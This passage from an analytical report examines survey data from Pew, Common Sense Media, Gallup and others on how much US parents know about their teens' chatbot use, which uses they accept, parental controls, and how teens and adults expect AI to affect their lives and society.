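The size of the gap also depends on the answers Pew offered. Parents could choose "not sure", but teens could only say yes or no. If Pew had required a yes or no from the 28% of parents who were unsure, and they had split in the same proportions as the other parents, about 21 points would have gone to "yes", for a total of 72%. Parents would then have appeared to overestimate their teens' use by eight points.

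### What the totals say about individual families

The 13-point gap may understate the share of parents who are unaware of their teen's chatbot use. Some parents may say yes when their teen says no, and each of these cases cancels out one of the opposite kind in the totals.

A two-by-two table of teens' and parents' answers shows what is possible. If *a* is the share of all pairs in which the teen reports using chatbots and the parent says yes, the totals determine the other three cells.

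| | Parent says yes | Parent does not say yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teen uses chatbots** | *a* | 64% − *a* | 64% |
| **Teen does not** | 51% − *a* | *a* − 15% | 36% |
| **Total** | 51% | 49% | 100% |

No cell can be negative, so *a* must be between 15% and 51%. The teen uses chatbots and the parent doesn't say yes in 64% − *a* of all pairs, which is between 13% and 49%. Dividing by 64% gives the share among teen users, which is between 20% and 77%.

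The upper limit is very unlikely, because it would require every teen who doesn't use chatbots to have a parent who says they do. If parents' answers were unrelated to what their teens do, *a* would be 64% × 51%, or about 33%. That would leave 31% of all pairs, or 49% of teen users, with a parent who doesn't say yes. Parents are presumably more accurate than chance, so the true figure is probably between 20% and 49% of teen users.

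If parents of teens who use chatbots are no more likely than other parents to say their teen doesn't use them, at most 18% of teen users have a parent who wrongly says this. Any other teen user whose parent doesn't report the use has a parent who is unsure or has never heard of chatbots.

Pew could replace these ranges with an actual figure because it interviewed both the parent and teen in each pair. The figure would depend slightly on whether Pew used its parent weights or its teen weights. But McClain and colleagues give only the totals, and nobody else seems to have published the pair-by-pair result as of early December 2026.

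### A survey that did compare the pairs

Pair-by-pair figures do exist for an earlier survey. Madden, Calvin and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn of the AI Era*, reported on 1,045 pairs of parents and teens aged 13 to 18, whom Ipsos surveyed for Common Sense Media in spring 2024. (Mary Madden later advised Pew on its questionnaire.) Of the teens, 763 had used some kind of generative AI. When asked whether their child had ever used it, the parents of these 763 answered:

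- yes: 37%
- no: 23%
- not sure: 39%

About six in ten teens who used chatbots had a parent who didn't know they did. Most of these parents were unsure, but nearly a quarter of all teen users had a parent who wrongly said their teen didn't use chatbots.

These results are worse for parents than Pew's totals suggest, since six in ten is above the 49% that Pew's figures would give if parents were only guessing. Parents may have learned more by autumn 2025, when chatbots had been in the news for longer. Common Sense Media's question was also harder, because its definition of generative AI included search engines with AI-written results, which more teens had used (56%) than chatbots (51%). A parent could easily know about a teen's use of ChatGPT and not think of a search engine.

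Parents in France also seem to underestimate their children's AI use. In a YouGov survey, 40% of 11- to 12-year-olds said they use general AI tools such as ChatGPT every week, but only 26% of parents realised this, according to Euronews' *French kids use AI far more than their parents think, survey finds* (2026). The parents' figure is about two-thirds of the children's, compared with four-fifths in Pew's survey. Part of the difference may be due to the question, because it is harder to know whether a child uses something weekly than whether they ever use it.

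### Whether to believe the teen or the parent

*What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) contrasts parents' perceptions with "what teens are actually doing". But Pew has only teens' own reports of what they do, so it is treating teens as better informants than their parents.

This is reasonable for the question of whether a teen uses chatbots at all. Parents rarely see the screen. Common Sense Media found in its June 2026 survey that 83% of AI users aged 13 to 15 and 94% aged 16 to 17 use AI on their own device. Others use it at school. When asked what adults may not know about AI, one child wrote, "They don't know that I use it in school often."

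Teens' chatbot use may also be brief. OpenAI says teens average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A parent could miss 15 minutes spread over an evening of homework. OpenAI's figures are a useful third source, but the company chose what to release and can't reliably tell which users are teenagers.

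Teens' answers about whether they use chatbots are less reliable when they say no. Few have a reason to invent chatbot use, but some have a reason to deny it, especially if a parent might see the answer. When a teen says no and the parent says yes, the parent may be right, for example because they saw ChatGPT open on the family laptop.

Parents and teens disagree about other parts of teens' lives too. *Three Things Parents Miss About Their Teens' Lives* (Rapaport and Silver, 2026) describes a national survey in which 27% of teens said they had missed school because of their mental health, for an average of eight days. Only 18% of parents said their teen had, for an average of five days. Parents usually know when a child stays home, but they may not know why, because a teen who feels too anxious to go in may say he has a stomach ache.

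The same article also compares the 30% of teens who often or almost always struggled with their mental health with the 18% of parents who were concerned about it. This comparison is less convincing. A parent can know that a child is struggling and not be very concerned, perhaps because the child already has a good therapist.

Chatbots raise the same problem as the missed school days. A parent may know that a teen uses ChatGPT without knowing that she asks it about her panic attacks. Most young people in RAND's second survey who sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told no one. Only the teen can report this kind of use, but parents may be better judges of some of its effects, such as whether she has stopped seeing friends or is sleeping less.

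Pew also interviewed only one parent in each family, and about two-thirds of those parents were women. When a father answers "not sure," the other parent may know that their son uses chatbots. The share of teens with no parent who knows is therefore probably smaller than the share whose surveyed parent didn't say yes.

### Conversations at home

Among all parents, 54% said yes when asked whether they ever talk with their teen about using chatbots, and 42% said no. The other 4% had not heard of chatbots. A parent who had mentioned ChatGPT to their teen only once, in passing, could say yes.

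In spring 2024, Madden and colleagues found that 45% of parents had discussed generative AI with their teen and 49% had not. The rise to 54% in Pew's survey probably reflects a real increase, although the two surveys worded the question differently and covered slightly different age groups.

Common Sense Media's June survey asked children whether a parent or guardian had talked with them "about how to use AI safely".

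| Group | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| All children aged 9 to 17 | 56% | 44% |
| Ages 13 to 17 | 57% | 43% |
| Children who use AI | 59% | 41% |
| Children who do not use AI | 36% | 64% |

Even among children who use AI daily, 34% had not had such a talk.

In the June survey, 57% of teens reported conversations, close to the 54% of parents who did in Pew's, but the questions differed. The June survey asked about safety, a narrower subject than chatbots in general, which would probably mean fewer yes answers. But its teens could count a talk with either parent, while Pew's parents answered only for themselves. The June survey also came five months later and covered all kinds of AI. These differences could have cancelled each other out, so the similar result doesn't necessarily confirm Pew's.

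Neither survey covered what parents said or whether it helped. One purpose of such talks is to make children willing to tell an adult when something goes wrong, but many don't. In the June survey, 17% of children who use chatbots said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. Only 33% of them had told a trusted adult the last time it happened, while 53% had not and 14% preferred not to say. These shares are rough because they come from only about 140 children.

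Parents have had little help from schools. In 2024, 83% of parents told Common Sense Media that their child's school had not communicated with them about generative AI. Axios' *AI is changing childhood. The guardrails aren't ready* (2025) overstates this by reporting that parents said schools "haven't addressed it". In the same survey, 35% of teens said their school had rules for generative AI, so some schools had evidently told students but not their families. In the French survey, commissioned by the Berlin nonprofit Interface, 42% of parents said they did not feel supported at all in helping their children use AI responsibly, according to The News International's *French parents underestimate children’s AI use, survey finds* (2026).

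### Which uses parents accept

Pew asked parents whether they would be okay with their teen using chatbots for each of the eight purposes on the teens' list. The table gives shares of all parents, and its last column gives the share of all teens who have used a chatbot for each purpose. It omits the 4% of parents who had not heard of chatbots.

| Purpose | Parents: OK | Parents: not OK | Parents: not sure | Teens who have done it |
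|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for information | 79% | 6% | 11% | 57% |
| Fun or entertainment | 69% | 11% | 16% | 47% |
| Create or edit images or videos | 66% | 14% | 15% | 38% |
| Summarize an article, book or video | 64% | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| Get help with schoolwork | 58% | 23% | 15% | 54% |
| Get news | 50% | 24% | 21% | 19% |
| Casual conversation | 28% | 45% | 23% | 16% |
| Get emotional support or advice | 18% | 58% | 20% | 12% |

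Emotional support is the only use of chatbots that a majority of parents reject. Casual conversation is the only other use that more parents reject than accept.

Parents are more cautious about teens using chatbots for schoolwork than for fun, by 11 points. Pew did not say what kind of schoolwork help it meant, so parents may have had cheating in mind. A parent who is happy for a chatbot to explain fractions but not to write an essay had to give one answer for both.

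The item on emotional support has a similar problem, since it combines comfort with practical advice, and parents who object to chatbots giving comfort might not mind them giving advice. Twenty percent of parents were unsure about this use, more than were okay with it.

For every purpose, the share of parents who are okay with their teen using chatbots that way is larger than the share of teens who have done so. These shares don't show whether teens stay within their own parents' limits. Anywhere from none to all of the 12% of teens who have sought emotional support from chatbots could have parents among the 18% who are okay with it. If parents' views had no connection with what their teens do, 82% of these teens would have a parent who is not okay with it, is unsure or has never heard of chatbots. Pew could calculate the real figure from its parent-teen pairs, as it could for overall use.

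The answers are also hypothetical for many families, since Pew asked parents regardless of whether their teen uses chatbots. A father who says he is fine with casual conversation may feel differently when he finds his daughter chatting with ChatGPT at midnight.

Fathers are more likely than mothers to accept their teens using chatbots for fun (74% compared with 64%), images (72% and 62%) and casual conversation (33% and 24%). Equal shares of fathers and mothers accept their use for schoolwork (58%) and emotional support (18%).

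### Differences by income and race

Parents with higher incomes are more likely to say that their teen uses chatbots and to talk with their teen about them.

| Household income | Parents who say their teen uses chatbots | Teens who use chatbots | Gap (points) | Parents who talk with their teen about chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 42% | 56% | 14 | 43% |
| $30,000 to $74,999 | 42% | 60% | 18 | 50% |
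| $75,000 or more | 54% | 66% | 12 | 56% |

The gap looks widest in the middle-income group, but chance could easily account for this, because the six-point difference between an 18-point gap and a 12-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points. The table is better evidence that a gap exists at every income level than that the gap is larger at one of them.

The next table shows how many parents in each group would be okay with each use.

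| Purpose | Under $30,000 | $30,000 to $74,999 | $75,000 or more | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for information | 67% | 70% | 83% | 79% | 82% | 74% |
| Fun or entertainment | 55% | 59% | 73% | 72% | 71% | 60% |
| Create or edit images or videos | 56% | 63% | 68% | 68% | 69% | 63% |
| Summarize an article, book or video | 62% | 56% | 66% | 62% | 74% | 60% |
| Get help with schoolwork | 59% | 55% | 59% | 54% | 66% | 60% |
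| Get news | 49% | 45% | 52% | 47% | 65% | 51% |
| Casual conversation | 28% | 22% | 30% | 28% | 32% | 22% |
| Get emotional support or advice | 30% | 16% | 18% | 17% | 27% | 18% |

Richer parents are more comfortable with teens using chatbots for information and fun, but the poorest parents are the most comfortable with teens using them for emotional support. The 12-point gap on emotional support (30% versus 18%) has a margin of error of about seven points. Perhaps parents who can't afford a therapist are more willing to accept a chatbot instead, though Pew did not publish any reasons.

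Parents' views on teens using chatbots for help with schoolwork hardly vary with income. Among both the poorest and the richest parents, 59% are okay with it, so greater permissiveness probably doesn't explain why teens in poorer households rely more on chatbots.

Black parents are more accepting than White or Hispanic parents of teens using chatbots for news, summaries and emotional support. Black teens are also the most likely to use them for each purpose. Parents' approval may encourage teens, or parents may become more relaxed about something their teen already does without harm. Before Pew's survey, Madden and colleagues also found more optimism among parents of Black teens, 37% of whom expected generative AI to have a positive effect on their teen's learning, compared with 21% of parents of White teens.

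However, teens' use of chatbots doesn't always match parents' approval. Hispanic parents are less comfortable than White parents with teens using chatbots for fun (60% compared with 72%), but Hispanic teens are at least as likely as White teens to use them this way (49% and 44%).

### Parental controls

Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for how many parents use controls on their teen's chatbot. Pew's published questions did not cover these controls, and ChatGPT's were only days old when most parents answered the survey.

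On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17, with stronger protections and more controls for parents. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically moves users to this version if they give an age in that range or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Some protections therefore apply even if parents do nothing.

ChatGPT's parental controls work only once a parent has linked their account to the teen's, according to 24matins' *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Until then, several sensitive settings stay on by default, including ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and the use of those conversations to train OpenAI's models.

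Requiring parents and teens to link accounts limits how many families ChatGPT's parental controls can reach. Parents who don't know their teen has an account are unlikely to link to it, and in autumn 2025 only 51% of parents said their teen used any chatbot. The controls also don't cover Gemini or Meta AI, which many teens use as well.

Linked accounts may not warn parents reliably either. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, is based on more than 4,000 prompts that testers sent before and after the launch. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, although it found that some protections held up, such as refusing explicit sexual role-play.

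Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Two alerts in 450 prompts is hard to interpret without knowing how many prompts should have triggered one. A system that alerted parents to every gloomy message would also fail, because parents would soon ignore it and teens would stop writing honestly. The lack of alerts after explicit talk of suicide is more worrying, because parents who have set up alerts may assume their child is fine when they don't receive one.

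### Whether talking or controls change what teens do

The surveys can't show whether safety talks work. In Common Sense Media's June survey, 59% of children who use AI had had a safety talk, compared with 36% of children who don't. Parents probably raise the subject because they see their child using AI, so the gap doesn't show that the talks lead children to use it. Talks could make children's use much safer even if surveys find more AI use among children who have had them.

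The evidence on school lessons is a little more informative. Among teens who used generative AI for school assignments in 2024, 55% of those who had discussed AI in class had checked its answers against other sources, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Madden and colleagues suggest that such lessons can encourage teens to read AI output sceptically. But age could explain some of the difference if older students have more of these lessons, since 55% of 15- to 18-year-olds had checked answers, compared with 35% of 13- and 14-year-olds. A teacher's lesson may also have different effects from a parent's advice.

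CivAI's *Parenting in the Age of AI* cites studies of social media in which active guidance from parents reduced risks better than strict limits did. The same may be true of chatbots, because teens can turn to another product if one is restricted, or switch devices, as many do to get around school blocks. But the comparison is imperfect because parents can't follow private chatbot conversations the way they might follow a teen's public posts.

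A proper test would randomly assign families to get help with linking accounts, a guide to talking about chatbots, or neither. Researchers could then compare how the teens use chatbots several months later, using device records as well as the teens' own reports. No such trial seems to have reported results yet.

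## What teens expect AI to do to their lives and to society

Teens are more hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. Pew asked all 1,458 teens whether AI's impact over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, first for society and then for "you, personally". The topline in McClain and colleagues gives these answers as percentages of all teens.

| Expected impact | On them personally | On society |
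|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 11% | 11% |
| Somewhat positive | 25% | 20% |
| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 34% |
| Somewhat negative | 12% | 18% |
| Very negative | 3% | 8% |
| Not sure | 17% | 8% |

Among US teens, 36% expect AI to have a positive effect on their own lives and 15% expect a negative one, a gap of 21 points. For society, 31% expect a positive effect and 26% a negative one, a gap of 5 points. The margin of error on each gap is about five points, so teens clearly lean positive about their own lives, but their views on society are barely distinguishable from an even split.

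Even the personal result is not a majority. About half of teens either expect good and bad in equal measure or aren't sure.

These questions were about AI in general, not only chatbots. Pew first told teens that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognizing or generating text or pictures. Teens may have had different technologies in mind when they answered, such as ChatGPT or a robot.

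### Why teens are more hopeful for themselves

Most of the 16-point gap between the two balances (positive minus negative answers) comes from the negative answers. The share of teens who expect a positive effect is five points higher for themselves than for society, while the share who expect a negative effect is 11 points lower. The share who aren't sure is nine points higher for the personal question, so some teens who think AI will harm society may not know what it will do to them. This uncertainty doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because among teens who gave an answer other than "not sure", 29% expect a negative effect on society and 18% expect one on themselves.

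Psychologists have found that people rate their own prospects above other people's. In a 1980 study, Neil Weinstein asked college students to compare their chances of various life events with their classmates' chances. On average, the students thought good events were more likely to happen to them and bad events less likely, which can't be true of the group as a whole.

Teens may have the same bias, but Pew's results don't prove it. Weinstein's students compared themselves with similar people, while "society" includes truck drivers, illustrators and everyone else who already has a career to lose. A 14-year-old who can still choose a job with AI in mind may have better prospects than a 50-year-old translator. If one worker in ten lost their job to AI, the other nine would be right to expect to keep theirs, but all ten could reasonably say AI was bad for society.

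Adults' answers about jobs show a similar pattern. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* reported that in June 2026, 71% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete. The questions differ, so both groups could be right. People also hear about far more harm than they suffer. In a poll of 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34, 3% said they had lost a job because of AI and 24% knew someone affected (Talev, 2026, *Youth poll*).

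Some of teens' optimism about how AI will affect their own lives may have little to do with AI. Gallup's *Walton Family Foundation Gen Z Research* (2026) found that Gen Z (born between 1997 and 2012) is generally optimistic about the future, although many feel less prepared for it. Teens who already expect their lives to go well will probably expect the same with AI.

The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. Pew always asked about society first and began the personal question with "And", which may have encouraged teens to draw a contrast. Between the two questions, Pew asked teens who had called the effect on society positive or negative to write down why. A boy who had just written about job losses may have thought about whether he would lose a job himself.

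A survey of adults suggests that writing down reasons did not create the gap between teens' expectations for themselves and for society. Pew asked 5,119 adults the same two questions in the same order, but without asking for reasons in between (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Adults were more negative than teens on both questions, with a balance of −8 for themselves and −24 for society, but the gap was also 16 points. Because both surveys asked about society first, Pew would have to randomize the order to find out whether it affected the answers.

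### The reasons teens gave

Pew asked teens for the main reason behind their expectations for society, but not behind their expectations for their own lives. The 470 teens who expected AI to have a positive effect on society and the 354 who expected a negative one answered in their own words. The table gives the most common reasons as percentages of each group.

| Why positive | Share of the 470 | Why negative | Share of the 354 |
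|---|---|---|---|
| Makes life better or easier | 30% | Overreliance, loss of critical thinking or creativity | 34% |
| Good for learning and getting information | 20% | Job loss | 25% |
| More efficient or productive | 19% | Misinformation, can't tell what's real | 13% |
| Good for jobs and work | 8% | Misuse, or AI as a threat | 13% |
| Technology is evolving, is the future | 8% | Loss of the human factor | 6% |
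| Good for students and schooling | 6% | Environmental impact | 6% |
| Improves health or health care | 5% | Bad for students and schooling | 5% |

Researchers usually turn written answers into percentages by reading a batch of them, listing the themes, and then marking every answer with the themes it contains. Two people often mark some of the same answers separately to see whether they agree. McClain and colleagues say only that they sorted the reasons into categories and allowed more than one per teen. One girl wrote that AI will make people lazy and afraid to be creative and will take away jobs, which fits the top two negative categories.

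Coders had to judge how to classify some answers. Another girl wrote that AI will do routine tasks and leave people more time for things they like, which could count as making life easier, being more efficient, or both. The 11-point difference between the two categories therefore depends partly on those judgments. Some answers about society also describe personal effects. One boy explained his positive view of AI's effect on society by saying that it helps him learn faster.

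The 34% who named overreliance or a loss of thinking and creativity make up only about 9% of all teens (34% × 26%), and those who named job loss make up between 6% and 7%. Pew did not ask the largest group, teens who expected equal good and bad, for their reasons.

These figures also don't measure how many teens share a worry, because people write down what comes to mind first. A direct question gets far more agreement. For *The AI Paradox* (2026), Gallup asked 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 how likely it was that AI designed mainly to complete tasks faster would make learning more difficult in the future. Eight in ten said very or somewhat likely. That wording encourages agreement because it describes AI built for speed, but Pew's 34% is surely a low estimate of how many pessimistic teens worry about overreliance.

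The worry is reasonable, since students in the experiments who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse once they had to work without it. Some teens may also have learned the worry from their parents. In Gallup's survey, 59% of school students had talked with their parents about AI. Of these, 83% had discussed how it may affect the world and 79% had discussed the risks of relying on it too much, but only 57% had discussed its importance for future careers.

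### AI compared with people at work

Pew also asked all teens how well today's AI would handle six tasks compared with people who do them for a living.

| Task | AI worse | AI better | About the same | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a hiring decision | 47% | 15% | 14% | 23% |
| Make a medical diagnosis | 38% | 22% | 14% | 25% |
| Write a song | 37% | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| Drive someone from one place to another | 36% | 22% | 20% | 20% |
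| Provide customer service | 33% | 32% | 18% | 17% |
| Teach a skill | 26% | 34% | 24% | 16% |

McClain and colleagues conclude that teens generally think AI would do worse than humans. That is true if one compares only "worse" with "better", but it leaves out the teens who think AI would do about as well. For example, 44% think AI would write a song at least as well as a professional, while 37% think it would do worse. More teens also think AI would at least match people at driving, customer service and teaching than think it would do worse. Hiring is the only task at which clearly more teens think AI would do worse than think it would at least match people, and even there just under half think it would do worse.

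Teaching is the only task at which more teens expect AI to do better than people than to do worse. It is also the task they know best, since they spend their days with teachers and most have used a chatbot for schoolwork. Few 15-year-olds have seen how a company hires people, so many of the teens' answers about hiring are probably guesses, and nearly a quarter said they weren't sure.

Someone can think AI would do a job well, such as sorting out a refund quickly, and still want a person to do it. In 2025, Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence* asked Gen Z adults to choose between a human and an AI version of five services at the same price. At least two-thirds preferred the human for each service, and only 10% preferred an AI customer service representative. The respondents were young adults, not teens.

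Teens were judging the AI of autumn 2025, which was considerably weaker than today's. AI has also become a more ordinary part of some of these tasks. According to Gallup, the share of school students who can use AI tools on a school computer rose from 36% in 2025 to 49% in early 2026. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) found in October that adults are generally open to AI for work from scheduling to diagnosis, as long as a human reviews it. Still, 47% expect AI to worsen relationships between patients and doctors, while 10% expect it to improve them. Teens who answered these questions now would have more experience with AI, though these figures don't measure how well it teaches or diagnoses.

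### Boys and girls

Boys are more optimistic than girls about AI. Forty-one percent of boys and 30% of girls expect it to affect them positively, while 35% of boys and 27% of girls expect it to have a positive effect on society. Each gap has a margin of error of about six points, so the 11-point gap in personal expectations could be as small as about five points, and the eight-point gap for society as small as about two.

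McClain and colleagues published a gender breakdown only for the positive answers, so it is unclear whether girls are more pessimistic than boys, more often unsure, or more likely to expect equal good and bad.

Boys are also more likely than girls to think AI would do better than people at customer service (36% compared with 27%), driving (27% and 19%) and teaching a skill (37% and 31%). McClain and colleagues found no gender difference for diagnosis, songwriting or hiring.

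Differences in use can't explain much of the gender gap, because boys and girls use chatbots at similar rates. The gap also appears among adults, with men more positive than women about AI's future. In Gallup's 2025 survey, young men were more likely to feel excited than anxious about AI, while young women were more likely to feel anxious than excited.

### Teens and adults

Pew surveyed adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, about four and a half months after the teens' interviews. The table combines the teens' answers with the adults' results by age from Pew's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact*. All figures are percentages of everyone in the age group.

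| Age | Society: positive | Society: negative | Balance | Personally: positive | Personally: negative | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 17 | 31% | 26% | +5 | 36% | 15% | +21 |
| 18 to 29 | 14% | 48% | −34 | 20% | 37% | −17 |
| 30 to 49 | 17% | 39% | −22 | 26% | 30% | −4 |
| 50 to 64 | 18% | 38% | −20 | 24% | 28% | −4 |
| 65 and older | 15% | 35% | −20 | 17% | 28% | −11 |

Teens are the only age group that leans positive on either question, and 18- to 29-year-olds are the most negative. The balance of positive over negative answers is 39 points lower among these young adults than among teens for society, and 38 points lower for their own lives. Such a sharp drop between neighbouring age groups is surprising enough to be a reason to doubt the surveys.

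### Whether age, date or wording explains the contrast

**Wording** probably explains little of the contrast. The two questions and their answer options were the same in both surveys. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), adults didn't see the definition of AI that teens saw. Pew instead asked them what kind of AI first came to mind and how often they interact with it. Twenty-nine percent named chatbots and 8% robots or science fiction. The definition may have made teens think of harmless tasks such as recognizing pictures, but one dry sentence seems unlikely to move the balance by 39 points. The question about reasons can't explain the contrast on society, because teens got it only after they had answered.

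The date matters more, because young people's opinions of AI were getting worse. Gallup surveyed Gen Z in 2025 and again from 24 February to 4 March 2026, just after Pew's adult survey.

| AI makes me feel | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 36% | 22% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 18% |
| Anxious | 41% | 42% |
| Angry | 22% | 31% |

Gallup followed the same generation, so its respondents were also a year older, but only about one in sixteen would have moved from school age to adulthood. Even if young adults were 30 points less excited than students, this would explain only about two points of the 14-point fall in excitement.

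Pew found a slower decline. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in June 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 19% to 14% and then 11%. The balance of excitement over concern dropped by 11 points between the last two surveys. If the decline was steady, only about four of those points occurred between the teen and adult surveys. Even all 11 would be less than a third of the 39-point contrast, although the comparison is rough because the questions differ.

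Age is the most likely explanation for most of the contrast in Pew's surveys. Gallup's 2025 survey asked students and young adults the same questions at the same time. Students were more likely to feel excited than anxious about AI, while young adults were more likely to feel anxious. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 74% of school students and 83% of Gen Z adults thought it likely that AI would make learning harder, according to The 74's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026). That nine-point difference is larger than its margin of error of about six points but much smaller than the contrast in Pew's surveys, so Gallup's results confirm the direction of the age difference but not its size.

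How Pew recruited respondents may have widened the gap between teens and young adults. Young adults had joined Pew's panel themselves, while teens needed a parent's permission to take part, and parents who are wary of AI may have refused more often. But even if the teens whose parents refused were all as negative about AI's effect on society as the average young adult, including them would lower the teens' balance from +5 to about −4, still 30 points above the young adults'.

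Young adults may be gloomier because they are closer to the job market. Gallup's Zach Hrynowski told Axios (*Gen Z's fading AI hype*, 2026) that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest about AI, and he suspects that poorer prospects for entry-level workers explain the growing anger. Among employed members of Gen Z, the share who think the risks of AI at work outweigh the benefits rose from 37% to 48% in a year. Pew's findings also fit this explanation, since people over 30, who are more likely to have established careers, are less negative than young adults.

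School students, by contrast, may still see AI mainly as something that helps with homework. Fifty-six percent told Gallup they would know how to use AI in their daily lives when they graduate, up 12 points in a year. Students also use AI more than young adults (56% use it at least weekly, compared with 48%), and frequent users feel better about it. In 2026, 44% of daily users were excited about AI, compared with 4% of those who never use it. This may be partly because people who already like AI use it more, and even daily users were less excited than the year before.

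If the job market is the cause, 17-year-olds should already be less hopeful than 13-year-olds. Pew has the data to check this, but McClain and colleagues break down teens' expectations only by gender. Today's teens could also stay more positive than the previous generation because they have had chatbots since middle school or earlier. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask the same teens again after they start looking for work.
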